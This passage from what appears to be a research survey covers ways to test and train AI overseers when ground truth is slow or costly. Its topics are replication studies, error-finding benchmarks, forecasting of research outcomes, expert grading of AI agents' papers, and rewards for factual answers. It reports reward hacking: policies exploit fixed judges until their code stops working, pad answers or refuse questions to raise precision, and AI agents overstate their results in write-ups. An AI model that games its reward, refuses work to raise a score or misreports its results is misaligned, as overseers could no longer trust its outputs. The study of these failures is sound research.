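*Replication games* (Brodeur, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) says that around half of studies fail to replicate in some areas of social science. The share of studies that fail to replicate can differ from the share of findings that are false. With the numbers above, 57.5% of replications would fail although only half of the findings are false, and an overseer who judged every finding correctly would agree with the replications only 87.5% of the time. An experimenter who uses replications as ground truth therefore has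 to allow for this label noise, which is worst where the replications are small.

### Checking published studies with and without AI

In their experiment, Brodeur and colleagues compared three ways of doing this work. Several of them work with the Institute for Replication, which checks published social science. At seven one-day events in 2024, the organisers randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Participants ranged from master's students to professors. Each team received a study from economics, political science or psychology, with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce a few of its results, look for errors and carry out two new robustness checks.

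Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to work entirely through ChatGPT. They gave it the article, code and data without reading them, and ran only the code it gave them. Each event included two studies with errors that the organisers had found earlier but not made public, so neither the participants nor ChatGPT could look them up.

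| Average result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes taken to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

A major error was one that could in theory affect the study's claims, such as a wrongly defined variable. AI assistance made no significant difference to reproduction, but assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as people working without AI. They found slightly more minor errors, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

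This looks like the over-reliance seen in experiments on factual claims, but the study's design does not isolate the cause. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that participants who cared about research standards may have tried harder in the human-only teams, while others left some of the responsibility to the AI. Nobody received a reward for finding more errors.

On average, teams missed about 85% of the known errors, and the published estimates imply that even human-only teams missed nearly 80%. An experimenter therefore should not treat one team's list of errors as complete. Otherwise, if a better overseer found real errors that were not on the list, the experiment would count them as false alarms.

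The AI results are now mainly of historical interest, because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. CORE-Bench tests the ability to reproduce published computational studies from their code and data. *AI R&D Automation*, a summary of recent progress, reports that GPT-4o scored 21.5% on it in September 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.5% in December 2025. A current AI-led team would therefore probably reproduce most of the twelve studies. It is less clear how many major errors the team would find, because code can run correctly without doing what the article says it does.

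### Finding errors that authors have admitted

An experimenter can avoid relying on one team's list by using papers whose authors or journals have confirmed a mistake. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark built from such papers. A model reads each paper and reports any errors it finds, and a grader checks whether the report includes the confirmed mistake.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) applied this test to SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers with faulty equations or proofs. A single response from Gemini 3.1 Pro identified more than half of the errors. The paper concludes that an online archive running one such check on every submission would have caught those errors before the papers appeared.

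This figure measures how many known errors the model finds, not how many of its warnings are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted papers contain a serious error. A checker that flags half of these and wrongly flags 10% of the sound papers would produce 25 correct warnings and 95 false ones. Authors might soon stop reading the warnings. A 2026 model's training data may also include text about some of the retractions, since SPOT appeared in 2025.

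A list of confirmed errors is also an incomplete answer key. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* warns that a paper may contain smaller errors that its authors never mentioned, or that their notice may not list every result the main error affects. A model gets no credit for finding a problem that is missing from the key. Conversely, a grader may give credit to a model that names the right theorem but gives an irrelevant reason for doubting it. The SPOT paper therefore recommends that an expert review what the models flag.

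Another problem is that SPOT contains only errors that somebody has noticed, and these may be easier to find than the ones that remain in the literature. Researchers could instead insert errors into sound papers, as DeepFact did with sentences from reports. They would then have a complete list of the inserted errors, but these may also be easier to find, because somebody had to think of them first.

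### Predicting which idea will work

An overseer can also judge a research idea before anyone has tested it. This is closer to assessing a research agenda than finding a coding error is, and the experiment later shows whether the judgment was right. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. The overseer reads descriptions of two methods, such as two ways of getting a language model to break its safety rules. Given a set of at least three benchmarks, the overseer then predicts which method will do better on more of them.

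The researchers extracted 1,585 test pairs of methods from conference papers. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper, so they had usually been tested in comparable experiments. People checked the pairs against the papers, and the rate of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5% over four more rounds of checking. The AI system was a version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding related papers.

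Twenty-five researchers in language processing judged 45 of the pairs, in groups of five that each spent a combined 45 minutes or so on a pair. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, no better than chance, while the AI system was right on 64.4%. The experts' accuracy was 60.0% when counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after seeing the results.

Wen and colleagues describe the difference between the system and the experts as a large margin, but the system got 29 of the 45 pairs right and the experts got 22. The standard error for guessing is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/45}$, or about 7.5 percentage points, so even the system's score is slightly less than two standard errors above chance. The experts clearly found the task very hard. It is less certain that the system is better than they are, although its accuracy of 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, which no experts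 attempted, shows that it had learned something useful.

The scoring was stricter for AI than for people. The researchers asked each model about every pair twice, once in each order, and counted the answer as wrong if it changed. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25% under this rule, so the untrained GPT-4.1's score of about 51% does not necessarily mean it was guessing this way.

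Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, repeated the exercise with 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a benchmark. A small model with 8 billion parameters reached 77.1% after training, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. These labels are noisier in one respect. Results on a leaderboard come from different papers, so a method may have scored higher because it used a larger model or more data. To reduce the effect of small differences, the researchers grouped the pairs by the gap between their scores and left out those with nearly equal scores.

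A correct prediction is more useful to an overseer if it comes with reasons. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning first, its accuracy fell to about 48%. Mule and colleagues had more success with a different training method, but their model was still less accurate when it gave reasons (71.35%) than when it didn't (77.1%). Both results suggest the gap between discrimination and critique that Saunders and colleagues described.

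### Predicting experiments from earlier ones

Descriptions of research ideas leave out much of what determines a result, such as the exact settings of the model a researcher wants to improve. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models this information and records of past experiments. They use "research world model" to mean a language model that predicts what a proposed change will do before anyone tries it.

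They collected 2,653 experimental records from nine settings, including training small language models from scratch and making a trained model run faster. The experiments used 171,862 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, or about 65 hours per record, so establishing the correct answers this way can take a lot of computation.

The researchers used rank correlation to measure how well the predicted order of the changes matched the actual order, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. With no records, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.506 across five settings. With records of other experiments in the same setting, it averaged 0.774. Records from different settings also raised the average, from 0.628 to 0.729, in a separate comparison of five settings.

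In one setting, the researchers compared 13 models. Their correlations ranged from −0.362 to 0.621 without records and from 0.638 to 0.896 with them, so the weakest model with records did better than the strongest one without them. For one model, raising reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest level improved the correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding records at the lowest level improved it to 0.892.

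This is promising for weak overseers, because good records may make up for a large difference in ability. But a developer would probably give the policy the same records, and the overseer might then still be behind.

Records of past experiments can also mislead. One proposal was to change the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, of a small model called Nanochat. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so a simple statistical method that looks for the most similar past experiments predicted an improvement of 0.018. An overseer who relied on precedent alone would have approved the change. But Nanochat already used an optimiser of the proposed type, and the change made it worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, without any records, predicted that the change would make it worse by 0.035.

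Another option is to start the experiment and judge it early. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, showed language models the first 20% of 682 training runs, along with their settings, descriptions and code, and asked them to predict the rest. The score was

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the forecast}}{\text{error of repeating the last visible value}}$$

with the ratio averaged over runs. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that is no better than assuming nothing will change scores 0.

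The best language model scored 0.66 on the smooth curves that many training runs produce, hardly better than the 0.62 of a method that only extends the curve. On the much noisier curves from reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method 0.13. Knowing what the experiment was about seems to have helped when the curve itself gave little information.

But no method could reliably predict which runs would fail. A method may therefore score well on average and still lack the ability that matters most to an overseer deciding whether to stop a run.

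### Keeping known results out

All four prediction tests used experiments that had already finished, so they are open to the same leakage as backtests of forecasters. The researchers took different precautions against this.

| Test | Main precautions | How results could still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | At least one idea in each test pair appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date | The model may know how the older idea performed elsewhere |
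| Mule and colleagues | No idea appeared in both the training pairs and the main test pairs, and descriptions left out names and results | The base model may have read the original papers |
| Wang and colleagues | The model never saw the outcome it had to predict, and records from other settings left out the same change and close variants | Published work may report similar changes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Runs that shared part of their history stayed on the same side of the split, and the researchers fixed the main test sets before testing any model | The language models may have seen the public logs |

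Two of the teams also used results that no model could have had access to. Wen and colleagues tested their system on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had already put into practice, and its accuracy was 63.6%, well below the 77% on published pairs. The sample is small and the ideas may have been harder to compare, so the drop does not prove that the system had relied on memorized results.

Zhao and colleagues trained a new set of models in which a change to the code took effect only after the visible 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs that differed in it. Assuming that the run ahead at the 20% point would stay ahead gave the right order only 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 must have relied on some knowledge of how such changes affect training, because they could not have found the order in the curves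 or in any published result.

Mule and colleagues built another test set of 705 pairs from other fields, using papers from 2024 or later. Models whose training data ends after these papers were published may have been trained on them.

Besides relying on memory, a model could do well by always choosing the newer idea, because papers usually report that their new method beats older ones. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas also did not make the system favour them.

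### When the original authors grade the answer

Choosing between two ideas is still much narrower than judging a whole project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had overseers judge whole projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call *shadow evaluation*. An AI agent receives the research question of an unpublished paper, works on it independently and writes its own paper. Researchers who wrote the original, and had spent months on the same question, then grade the agent's paper.

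The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and computing power for experiments.

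The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They were impressed by how well the agents had searched the literature and run hundreds of experiments, and they found the first hypotheses reasonable. But the agents had tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoned them too quickly. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Its grader, Viet Nguyen, called this a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

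The researchers read the agents' code and logs and found no sign that the agents had misreported experiments in either paper. Helper agents had invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. One agent supplied a script that reproduced all of its paper's results, so reproducing them would have revealed no problems with that paper. Its weaknesses were in the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them, and dense, heavily qualified writing made these weaknesses harder to see.

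AI reviewers noticed many of the same weaknesses. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer built into the agents' setup never recommended acceptance. It pointed out, for instance, that testing six hand-designed measures could not show that no measure would work. But it usually gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright, and it listed the decisive flaws among many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding qualifications. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts. When a policy can choose among several overseers, the most lenient one may have the most influence.

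Kirgis and colleagues see this as a possible generation–verification gap, because the AI reviewers seemed to recognise poor research that the agents could not improve. They also point out that the evidence is weak, since both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. A better test would include good papers as well as bad ones.

The experts are a better source of truth here than ordinary peer review. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Still, the experts knew that an AI had written the papers they graded, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Some of the study's leaders are also known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. A repeat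 of the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but two research questions are a very small sample.

### Measuring what an agent claims to have achieved

If a project aims to improve a measurable result, an experimenter can test the finished method instead of asking experts about the paper. The research organisation Epoch AI did this in InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). AI agents had to invent a training technique that worked as well as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

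The score was the share of the human technique's improvement that the agent's technique achieved. For example, if the human technique raised a test result from 40 to 60, an agent whose technique raised it to 43 would score 15%. The better agent, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 15%. The other, which ran on Claude Fable 5, scored 2%, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Two newer models scored higher, though still below 100%. However, they already had information about the human technique.

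Fable 5's low score may partly reflect Anthropic's deliberate limits on the model's abilities in frontier AI research, which Kirgis and colleagues give as their reason for not using it for their own agents. A single human technique is also a narrow standard, since an agent might do badly on this problem and well on another.

The measured scores showed that the agents had overstated their achievements in their write-ups. Someone who had only the write-ups would have had to spot the overstatement in the text or repeat the experiments. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, the reported numbers were sound but the conclusions were not. Measuring the result exposes an exaggerated improvement, but it can't show whether an agent asked a worthwhile question or gave up on a good idea too early.

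Work of this kind would suit an experiment in which overseers read an agent's write-up and estimate what share of the human improvement the agent achieved, first alone and then with the help of an AI reviewer or a debate. The experimenter would compare both estimates with the measured share. Some write-ups should describe methods that match the human improvement, so that overseers cannot score well by doubting every claim.

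## What happens when models are trained on costly or late truth

In most of the experiments described so far, the overseer's verdicts had no effect on the answers it judged. In training, the verdicts become the reward, so the policy learns to produce whatever the overseer accepts.

Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and a judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge is then 92.5% accurate. Suppose also that the wrong answers it accepts are exactly those that cite a real but irrelevant study. Training will make such wrong answers more common. If the policy ended up writing nothing else, the same judge would accept every answer and be wrong every time. Wang's experiment with maths problems was a milder case of this, in which the share of accepted answers rose while the share of correct ones fell.

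A test bed therefore has to measure how well an overseer judges both ordinary answers and answers that selection or training has optimized for its approval.

### Picking the best of N answers

Best-of-N selection puts this kind of pressure on a judge without any training. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, worked out its effect in a simple model. Let $G$ be the true quality of an answer and $P$ the judge's score, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, then

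$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is standard normal noise, independent of the judge's scores. Selection depends only on those scores, so the noise in the chosen answer still averages zero. The expected true quality of the chosen answer is therefore

$$E[G_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho \, E[\max(P_1, \dots, P_N)]$$

The expected maximum of 16 standard normal draws is about 1.77. A perfect judge choosing from 16 answers therefore picks one that is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations better than the mean, while a judge with $\rho = 0.5$ picks one that is only 0.88 better. The weaker judge still gives its choice an average score of 1.77, so it overrates the answer by 0.88 on average.

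Drawing more answers makes up for a poor judge very slowly. With 1,000 answers, the judge with $\rho = 0.5$ reaches 1.62, still less than the perfect judge gets from 16. It would need nearly 3,000 to catch up. (A simpler formula, $N^{1/\rho^2}$, gives 65,536, but it is accurate only for extremely large $N$.)

In this model, more selection always helps, however poor the judge, as long as $\rho$ is above zero. In Reddy M and Karmakar's tests, it did not always help. They generated short programs in an invented language with six commands, and a simple statistical judge scored the programs without running them. The true quality of the judge's choices peaked at around 512 candidates. By 2,048 candidates it had fallen to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while selection by running the programs reached 0.83. In a richer language with ten commands, quality levelled off instead of falling, and with a stronger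 judge it was still rising at 4,096 candidates.

The correlation also predicted a judge's performance poorly. In the richer language, a judge with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 32% of what a perfect judge would have achieved from 4,096 candidates. Claude Haiku 4.5, judging real Python code without running it, had a correlation of only 0.12 but achieved 74% from 32 candidates. Part of that 74% comes from the calculation. Reddy M and Karmakar divided one average test result by another, so even a judge that picked at random would have scored well above zero.

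They attribute the rest of the discrepancy to the language model giving many programs similar scores, which lowers the ordinary correlation but affects the ranking less. When they used rank correlation instead, the typical error in predicting the language model's performance as a judge fell from 79 percentage points to 4. For the simple judge in the richer language, an error of about 14 points remained, because its mistakes followed patterns in the programs rather than being random.

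Selection can find a judge's mistakes even if nobody is trying to deceive it. From each set of 32 ordinary programs, the researchers picked the one that Haiku, the judge, had overrated most. On average, Haiku scored these programs 0.53 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also told a model to write subtly wrong code that would fool the judge, but most of the code was correct, so this showed little about deliberate deception.

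An experimenter can measure this effect by drawing a large set of answers once, then testing the judge on smaller samples of each size $N$ from that set. If the truth is hard to establish, checking only the answers the judge chose is enough to show whether their quality falls as $N$ grows, but comparing the judge with a perfect one requires the truth about every candidate. Forecasts are unusually convenient because a single outcome can be used to score every candidate forecast on a question.

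### A fixed judge and a judge that keeps learning

Training can exploit a judge more thoroughly than selection does, because the model can learn to write answers that it would almost never have produced before. Reddy M and Karmakar tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that wrote short Python programs. They trained it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and makes the above-average ones more likely.

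The judge was again a simple statistical model that used features of the code without running it. The researchers fitted it to 1,600 programs with known test results. In one run, they left the judge unchanged. In another, they refitted it every 25 steps, using test results for 10% of the programs the policy had written since the last refit. In a third, they did the same with a language model's estimates in place of test results, and in a fourth, they used the tests themselves as the reward. The table gives results after 400 steps, on a scale from 0 to 1.

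| Source of the reward | Average reward at the end | Average test result at the end | Best test result during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed judge | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Judge refitted on a language model's estimates | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Judge refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| The tests themselves | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

With the fixed judge, the reward rose while the programs stopped working, and the policy ended up writing useless fragments of about 17 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). With the judge refitted on test results, the policy still wrote programs of ordinary length, and its final test result was 86% of the result from training directly on the tests.

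Regular updates helped even when the labels were poor. Refitting on the language model's estimates prevented much of the collapse, although they were wrong by 0.32 on average. Refitting on real results helped considerably more. The figures in the last column are the highest of many short stretches of training, so luck inflates them. This may be partly why even the policy trained on the tests finished below its best, but it can't explain a fall from 0.617 to 0.063.

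The researchers had hoped that the checked programs would also warn a developer when the policy was exploiting the judge, because the judge's scores on that 10% would move away from the test results. Refitting repaired the judge, but the checked programs didn't give a usable warning. Over 15 refits, the size of the judge's error on them had almost no relation to how much it was overrating the policy's work at the time (a rank correlation of 0.06).

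In a separate experiment, the researchers adjusted a language model judge's scores to match test results better on average. This cut the judge's typical error by 30% but raised the average overrating of the most overrated programs from 0.52 to 0.76. An adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order also cannot change which answer the judge prefers. Showing the judge a list of its past mistakes increased its errors, while a separate model that combined the judge's score with features of the code reduced them.

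It is less clear which answers to check. A random sample is right for estimating accuracy, but checking the answers a judge ranks highest may be better for repairing it, because its mistakes do the most harm there. In the invented language, 300 labels chosen this way were more useful than 3,000 random ones. On real Python code the advantage disappeared, and the researchers could not find out why.

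These findings all come from one training run per condition, with a very small policy and a deliberately simple judge. The experiment also used test results in place of slow real-world truth. They were available almost at once, so each refit corrected the judge on programs the policy had just written. If the truth took six months to learn, the corrections would apply to answers the policy might have stopped giving long before. A developer would have to pause training or accept a judge that was always out of date.

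### Forecasters trained on outcomes

When an event such as an election settles a question, developers can use the outcome as the reward, without a judge. A model that only reports a probability then can't earn reward by persuading a judge, although it might be able to influence some of the events it forecasts. However, a single outcome is a noisy signal.

Levy tested how much this noise matters by training a small model on school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version of the training rewarded the model for coming close to the right number. Another treated that number as a percentage chance, drew "yes" or "no" at random with that chance, and rewarded the model for coming close to 100 for "yes" or 0 for "no". After 512 examples, the model was right about 75% of the time when trained on the true numbers and 65% when trained on the random outcomes. Rewarding only the format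 of the answer gave about 67.5%, so training on outcomes was on average worse than training on format alone. In a further experiment on real forecasting questions, models trained on outcomes came to give every event a 50% chance.

Later work has had better results. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,120 questions they generated from news articles. The model saw only articles from before each forecast date and received a logarithmic score as its reward. A separate language model with access to later news judged the outcomes. On 293 questions from Metaculus, the trained model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. Its calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities it gave and how often the events happened, fell from 0.218 to 0.104. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model improved the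 Brier score only to 0.239, so most of the gain did not come from averaging out noise.

A detail of the training method may partly explain the different results. GRPO normally subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Turtel and colleagues left out the division, while Levy kept it. In a note added in October 2026, Levy wrote that this weakens the thesis's results on training with outcomes.

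Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, explain what goes wrong. Let $q_k$ be the true chance of outcome $k$, given what the forecaster has read, and let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of the scores that the sampled forecasts would get if $k$ happened. With large groups, and ignoring a small constant, dividing by the standard deviation pushes the forecaster towards the probabilities

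$$\tilde q_k = \frac{q_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q_j/\sigma_j}$$

These match the true chances only if the scores vary equally for every outcome, which they usually don't. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the sampled forecasts are all close to 80%. Under the Brier score, small differences between the forecasts change the score about four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. The division therefore gives "no" outcomes a quarter of their proper weight compared with "yes" outcomes, and the target becomes 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2/4), or about 94%. Once the forecasts reach 94%, the same calculation gives a target of about 98%. Training therefore makes a correct forecast overconfident, even though the scoring rule is proper.

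Ye and colleagues confirmed the effect by training the same model with and without the division. With the division, the model became overconfident, and its Brier and logarithmic scores got steadily worse. Its accuracy, measured by how often the outcome it rated most likely came true, did not change significantly, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the problem. Levy's models settled on 50% instead of becoming overconfident, so the division may not fully explain their behaviour.

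Ye and colleagues' own system, AlphaBet, learns to look for evidence as well as to give a probability. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, another open model, on 1,028 resolved events from Polymarket. It forecast most of them on several dates, searching only news available at the time. The training improved its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on later Polymarket events and from 0.612 to 0.528 on FutureX, another set of forecasting questions. These scores add up the errors for all the possible outcomes, so they run from 0 to 2. Training on a single date per event improved the Polymarket score less, to 0.668.

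To find out where the gain came from, the researchers gave the trained and untrained models the same articles. The trained model's score was better by about 0.06. Either model's score improved by about 0.015 when it read the articles the trained model had found instead of those the untrained model had found. So AlphaBet mainly learned to draw better conclusions from evidence, and improved only slightly at finding it.

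In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to search, using 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. The model, Qwen3.5-35B, could not see market prices. Training reduced its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 new questions, the trained model scored 0.254 (lower is better), compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers present this as beating the best general models they tested, but a difference of 0.002 on 265 questions is negligible, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.250, better than both models.

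The next table compares the three systems with a forecaster that gives every outcome an equal chance. Lower scores are better, but only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Trained model | Test | Equal chances | After training | Untrained comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 293 Metaculus questions | 0.250 | 0.179 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 230 Polymarket events | 0.771 | 0.626 | 0.624 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
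| GLM-4.5-Air | 343 FutureX events | 0.680 | 0.528 | 0.497 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 265 Polymarket questions | 0.250 | 0.254 | 0.256 (Claude Opus 4.5) |

Training on outcomes can therefore bring a fairly small model close to a much larger one, but it has not made these models better than the market. The crowd scored 0.189 on the questions that Afifi and colleagues used, and AlphaBet's logarithmic scores were also clearly worse than the crowd's.

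Scoring only the outcome can also reward poor reasoning. Afifi and colleagues published the full record of one forecast, made as if on 11 June 2026, of whether President Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of that month. The trained model searched for Trump's policy in the 2024 campaign, read about his 2018 withdrawal from the nuclear agreement, and gave a 20% chance. No meeting took place, so the forecast received an excellent Brier score of 0.04, even though its evidence was about two years old. Such luck should average out over thousands of questions, but an overseer who wanted to know whether the reasoning was sound would have to read it.

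The three teams trained on past events, so they did not have to wait for the outcomes. As in backtesting, their results depend on how well they kept later information from the model.

### Rewards for factual claims

No later event settles whether the claims in a long answer are true, and people check them too slowly to score thousands of answers during training. Researchers therefore use automatic retrieval and checking to compute the reward. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Xilun Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut the time to check an answer from two minutes to less than five seconds by running the steps in parallel. But an automatic checker, like other judges, has weaknesses that the policy can exploit.

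The easiest way for a model to exploit a reward for precision, the share of its claims that are supported, is to say less. An answer with one safe fact scores as well as an answer with 50 correct facts and is much easier to write. If the reward also counts the number of supported claims, the model can add facts that are true but irrelevant. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of the researchers' model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

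Their reward for a well-formed answer has three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the number of all claims, so the first term is close to precision. The second term rewards detail. $B$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the importance of detail and relevance.

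The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different combinations of the terms. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
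| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

GPT-4o ranked the answers from the most precise version lowest. Xilun Chen and colleagues found that this version had padded its answers with true but less relevant general statements. Adding the relevance term lowered precision slightly and made the answers better than the original model's. But the term relies on a language model's judgment, so a model trained for longer might learn to exploit it too.

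Amatya and colleagues were less successful when they independently tried to repeat this work. They trained the same Llama model with this method and four others, and none of the five substantially improved on the untrained model on a common set of tests. They ran this method for only about a tenth of the original training, so the result does not refute the published gains. They confirmed that the reward rises as an answer includes more irrelevant claims, which leaves room for padding. But this short training run did not clearly produce more padding. Irrelevant claims appeared in 36% to 46% of biographies from each model that answered at length, and the model trained on this reward was at the bottom of that range.

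Two of the other methods show how a reward designed for short questions can encourage a model to say little or nothing. One gives 2 points for a correct answer, subtracts 1 for a wrong one and gives 1 for declining to answer. If the model has a chance $c$ of being right, answering earns an average of $2c - (1-c)$, which exceeds 1 only if $c$ is above two-thirds. The published model trained with this reward declined most of the questions on a hard factual test, and its reported score rose largely because the measure excluded those questions. The other method rewarded brief answers, and its model often answered requests for a biography with a single short sentence. This gave it the highest precision of all the models, but its biographies averaged only 0.4 supported claims each.

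### Closing one loophole at a time

Copying is another shortcut when a model writes its answer from supplied documents, because a sentence taken straight from a document is almost always supported by it. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, rewarded a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for the share of its sentences that the documents supported. They also tried two common defences, penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour and for copying.

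| Training | Reward | Words per answer | Copied text | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 74 | 38.8% | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 14 | 72.8% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With penalty for moving away | 92.3 | 60 | 39.2% | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With penalty for copying | 92.0 | 37 | 11.8% | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

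An empty sentence is one that needs no evidence beyond the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Each penalty prevented one shortcut but led the model to another. The model refused most of the questions when it was penalized for copying.

Pham and colleagues then changed the reward so that a sentence gets credit only if the model wrote it in its own words, it says more than the question does, and the documents support it. Training also compares each sentence with all the other sentences sampled for the same question, so a copied sentence no longer benefits from being in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, the method typically lowered the error rate in sentences the models wrote themselves by 38% and produced 46% more supported sentences of this kind. Two AI judges rated the answers about as highly as the original models' answers,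 and higher than those from the other training methods. Rewarding quotations and paraphrases equally can't teach a model to write accurately in its own words, though some readers may prefer exact quotations.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward, which is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Adding easy facts therefore can't raise an answer's reward, while a single detected error reduces it to 0. On biographies, training reduced the number of claims an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model made per answer from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. The model's score on a standard test of general helpfulness fell from 54.7 to 53.9, whereas a model rewarded for the share of its claims that were supported scored 42.2.

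An all-or-nothing reward still favours short answers. If each claim has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims is free of errors 74% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 54%. Tong Chen and colleagues relied on a penalty for moving away from the original model to prevent this, and when they made the penalty too weak, the answers became brief and uninformative. A false claim also goes unpenalised if no retrieved document contradicts it, so a model could learn to make its mistakes on obscure subjects.

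Other researchers start from a list of what a good answer should contain. A reward for covering the list can be high even if the rest of the answer is poor, so *Eat Your Precision* (2026) also measures the share of the answer that is necessary and correct. It combines this share with coverage in a weighted harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts with a model trained to estimate whether claims are true, which avoids searching the web during training. Both approaches discourage very short answers as well as padding, but someone has to write a list for every question, and a true and useful fact missing from it may not be rewarded.

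Errors in the checker also affect what a policy learns in less visible ways. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims and compared the labels with those of VeriScore, the automatic checker that Xilun Chen and colleagues had used. Where the two people agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. Many of the claims it rejected were true, and it probably rejected them because the search had not found the evidence. A policy trained on these verdicts could learn to avoid facts that are hard to look up, which would raise its measured precision.

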